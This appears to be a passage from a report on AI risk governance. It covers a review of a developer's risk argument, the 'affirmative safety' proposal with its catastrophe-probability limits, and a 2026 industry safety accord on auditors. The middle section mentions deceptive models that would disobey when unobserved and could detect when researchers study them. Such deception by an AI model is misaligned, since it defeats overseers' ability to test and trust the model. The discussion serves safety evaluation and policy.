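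A reviewer can also agree with a conclusion but reject the argument for it. In a February report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that a staff survey offered as evidence was weak evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. This matters for rare disasters because a company that was right for poor reasons may use the same reasoning on a more dangerous model.

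### Making the developer prove it

Reviewers usually look for faults in a developer's argument, and if they find none, the release goes ahead. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, would reverse this. A regulator would set a limit for each kind of catastrophe, and a developer could not build or release a high-risk system until it had shown that its risk was below every limit. The limits they offer as illustrations are:

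| Highest acceptable probability | Kind of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Biological weapons; major cyberattacks; other major threats to national security; widespread loss of control |
| 1 in 10,000 | Misinformation that threatens democracy or national security; widespread discrimination |
| 1 in 1,000 | Extreme concentration of power; sudden economic shock |

The list is broader than California's definition because it includes slow damage to a society. But the limits don't specify a time period. Because they also add up, a developer that only just met all eight limits could have about a 1 in 450 chance of causing at least one of these disasters, mostly from the two in the last row.

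Wasil and colleagues compare their approach, affirmative safety, with the AI RMF, which is voluntary, sets no risk tolerance and covers every kind of AI system. They strongly agree with NIST that work should stop when catastrophic risks are present, but want a regulator to decide when such risks are present. The approaches differ most in practice when the evidence is inconclusive. If a developer's tests reveal no danger but can show only that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, the developer may decide under the AI RMF that this is good enough. Under affirmative safety, it cannot release the model, because it hasn't shown that the risk is below 1 in 100,000.

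Tests alone could hardly ever show that the chance of catastrophe is below a limit of 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, that would take about 300,000 independent trials without a catastrophe, and each trial would have to be a realistic opportunity for one. The developer must therefore rely on an argument, which may be flawed. If a flaw would leave a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe, the regulator would have to be at least 99.9 per cent sure that the argument is sound to conclude that the limit is met.

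As with the earlier estimates, a second, independent argument would help a lot. Even if each argument had a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, the risk would be about one in a million, well below the limit.

Wasil and colleagues suggest several kinds of evidence that could support separate arguments. Behavioural evidence comes from a model's outputs, cognitive evidence from its internal workings, and developmental evidence from how the developer built it. They also suggest using evidence about the organisation, such as its security, safety culture and readiness for emergencies. Cognitive evidence is especially useful for assessing loss of control because a deceptive model could behave perfectly during every behavioural test. In one proposed test, researchers train models that behave identically, but some would disobey if they inferred that nobody was paying attention. The developer must then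 identify those models using only evidence from their internal workings.

Even if the developer's tools caught all 50 deceptive models in such a test, they could still miss up to 6 per cent of similar ones, and a model that became deceptive by accident might not be similar. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no findings about the inner workings of models that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. The different kinds of evidence may also fail together if, for example, a model can detect when researchers are studying it.

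If applied strictly, affirmative safety might therefore prevent the release of any frontier model for years, which some of its supporters would welcome. A regulator that didn't want this result would be under pressure to accept weak arguments, and the limit would then no longer be strict in practice. Even so, the approach makes the developer responsible for gaps in the evidence, which is fairer to outsiders than letting the developer treat each gap as permission to proceed.

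### What the White House accord's auditors would examine

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised to hire outside auditors in a voluntary accord they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

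According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on them.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team; engage an outside auditor; publish a plan and timetable for technical safeguards |
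| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those safeguards; try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is complying |

The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

None of the five commitments mentions a harm or a victim. An audit of controls normally tests whether a company follows its own rules. For example, if a manager must approve every agent's network access, the auditor might check whether 100 agents have that approval. If they all do, the audit shows that managers are approving access, but not whether the access is safe. In the earlier example, where a developer replaces its coding model overnight with a much more capable one, every control could pass an audit the next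 morning even though the company was already in a hazardous state.

An auditor would therefore examine harm to society only if the standards referred to it or the contract required it. A company could include it, for example by adopting the standard that its safeguards must stop a stated share of expert attempts to get help with a biological weapon. The auditor could then hire experts to make those attempts. "Model safety" is also broad enough to cover deaths outside the company. But each company writes its own standards and chooses its own auditor, and has little commercial reason to pay for a test it might fail.

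Even a demanding audit would probably miss slow damage to a society, because a company's internal controls don't show how many courts and newsrooms rely on its model. Somebody would have to collect that information from the model's users, and the companies have not committed to doing so.

The companies have four weeks to hire auditors, but the standards aren't due until a month after that, so an auditor may sign a contract before anyone knows what the audit will measure. Directors who want the audit to cover deaths outside the company, or to include a right to publish what the company withheld, would do best to put that in the contract now.
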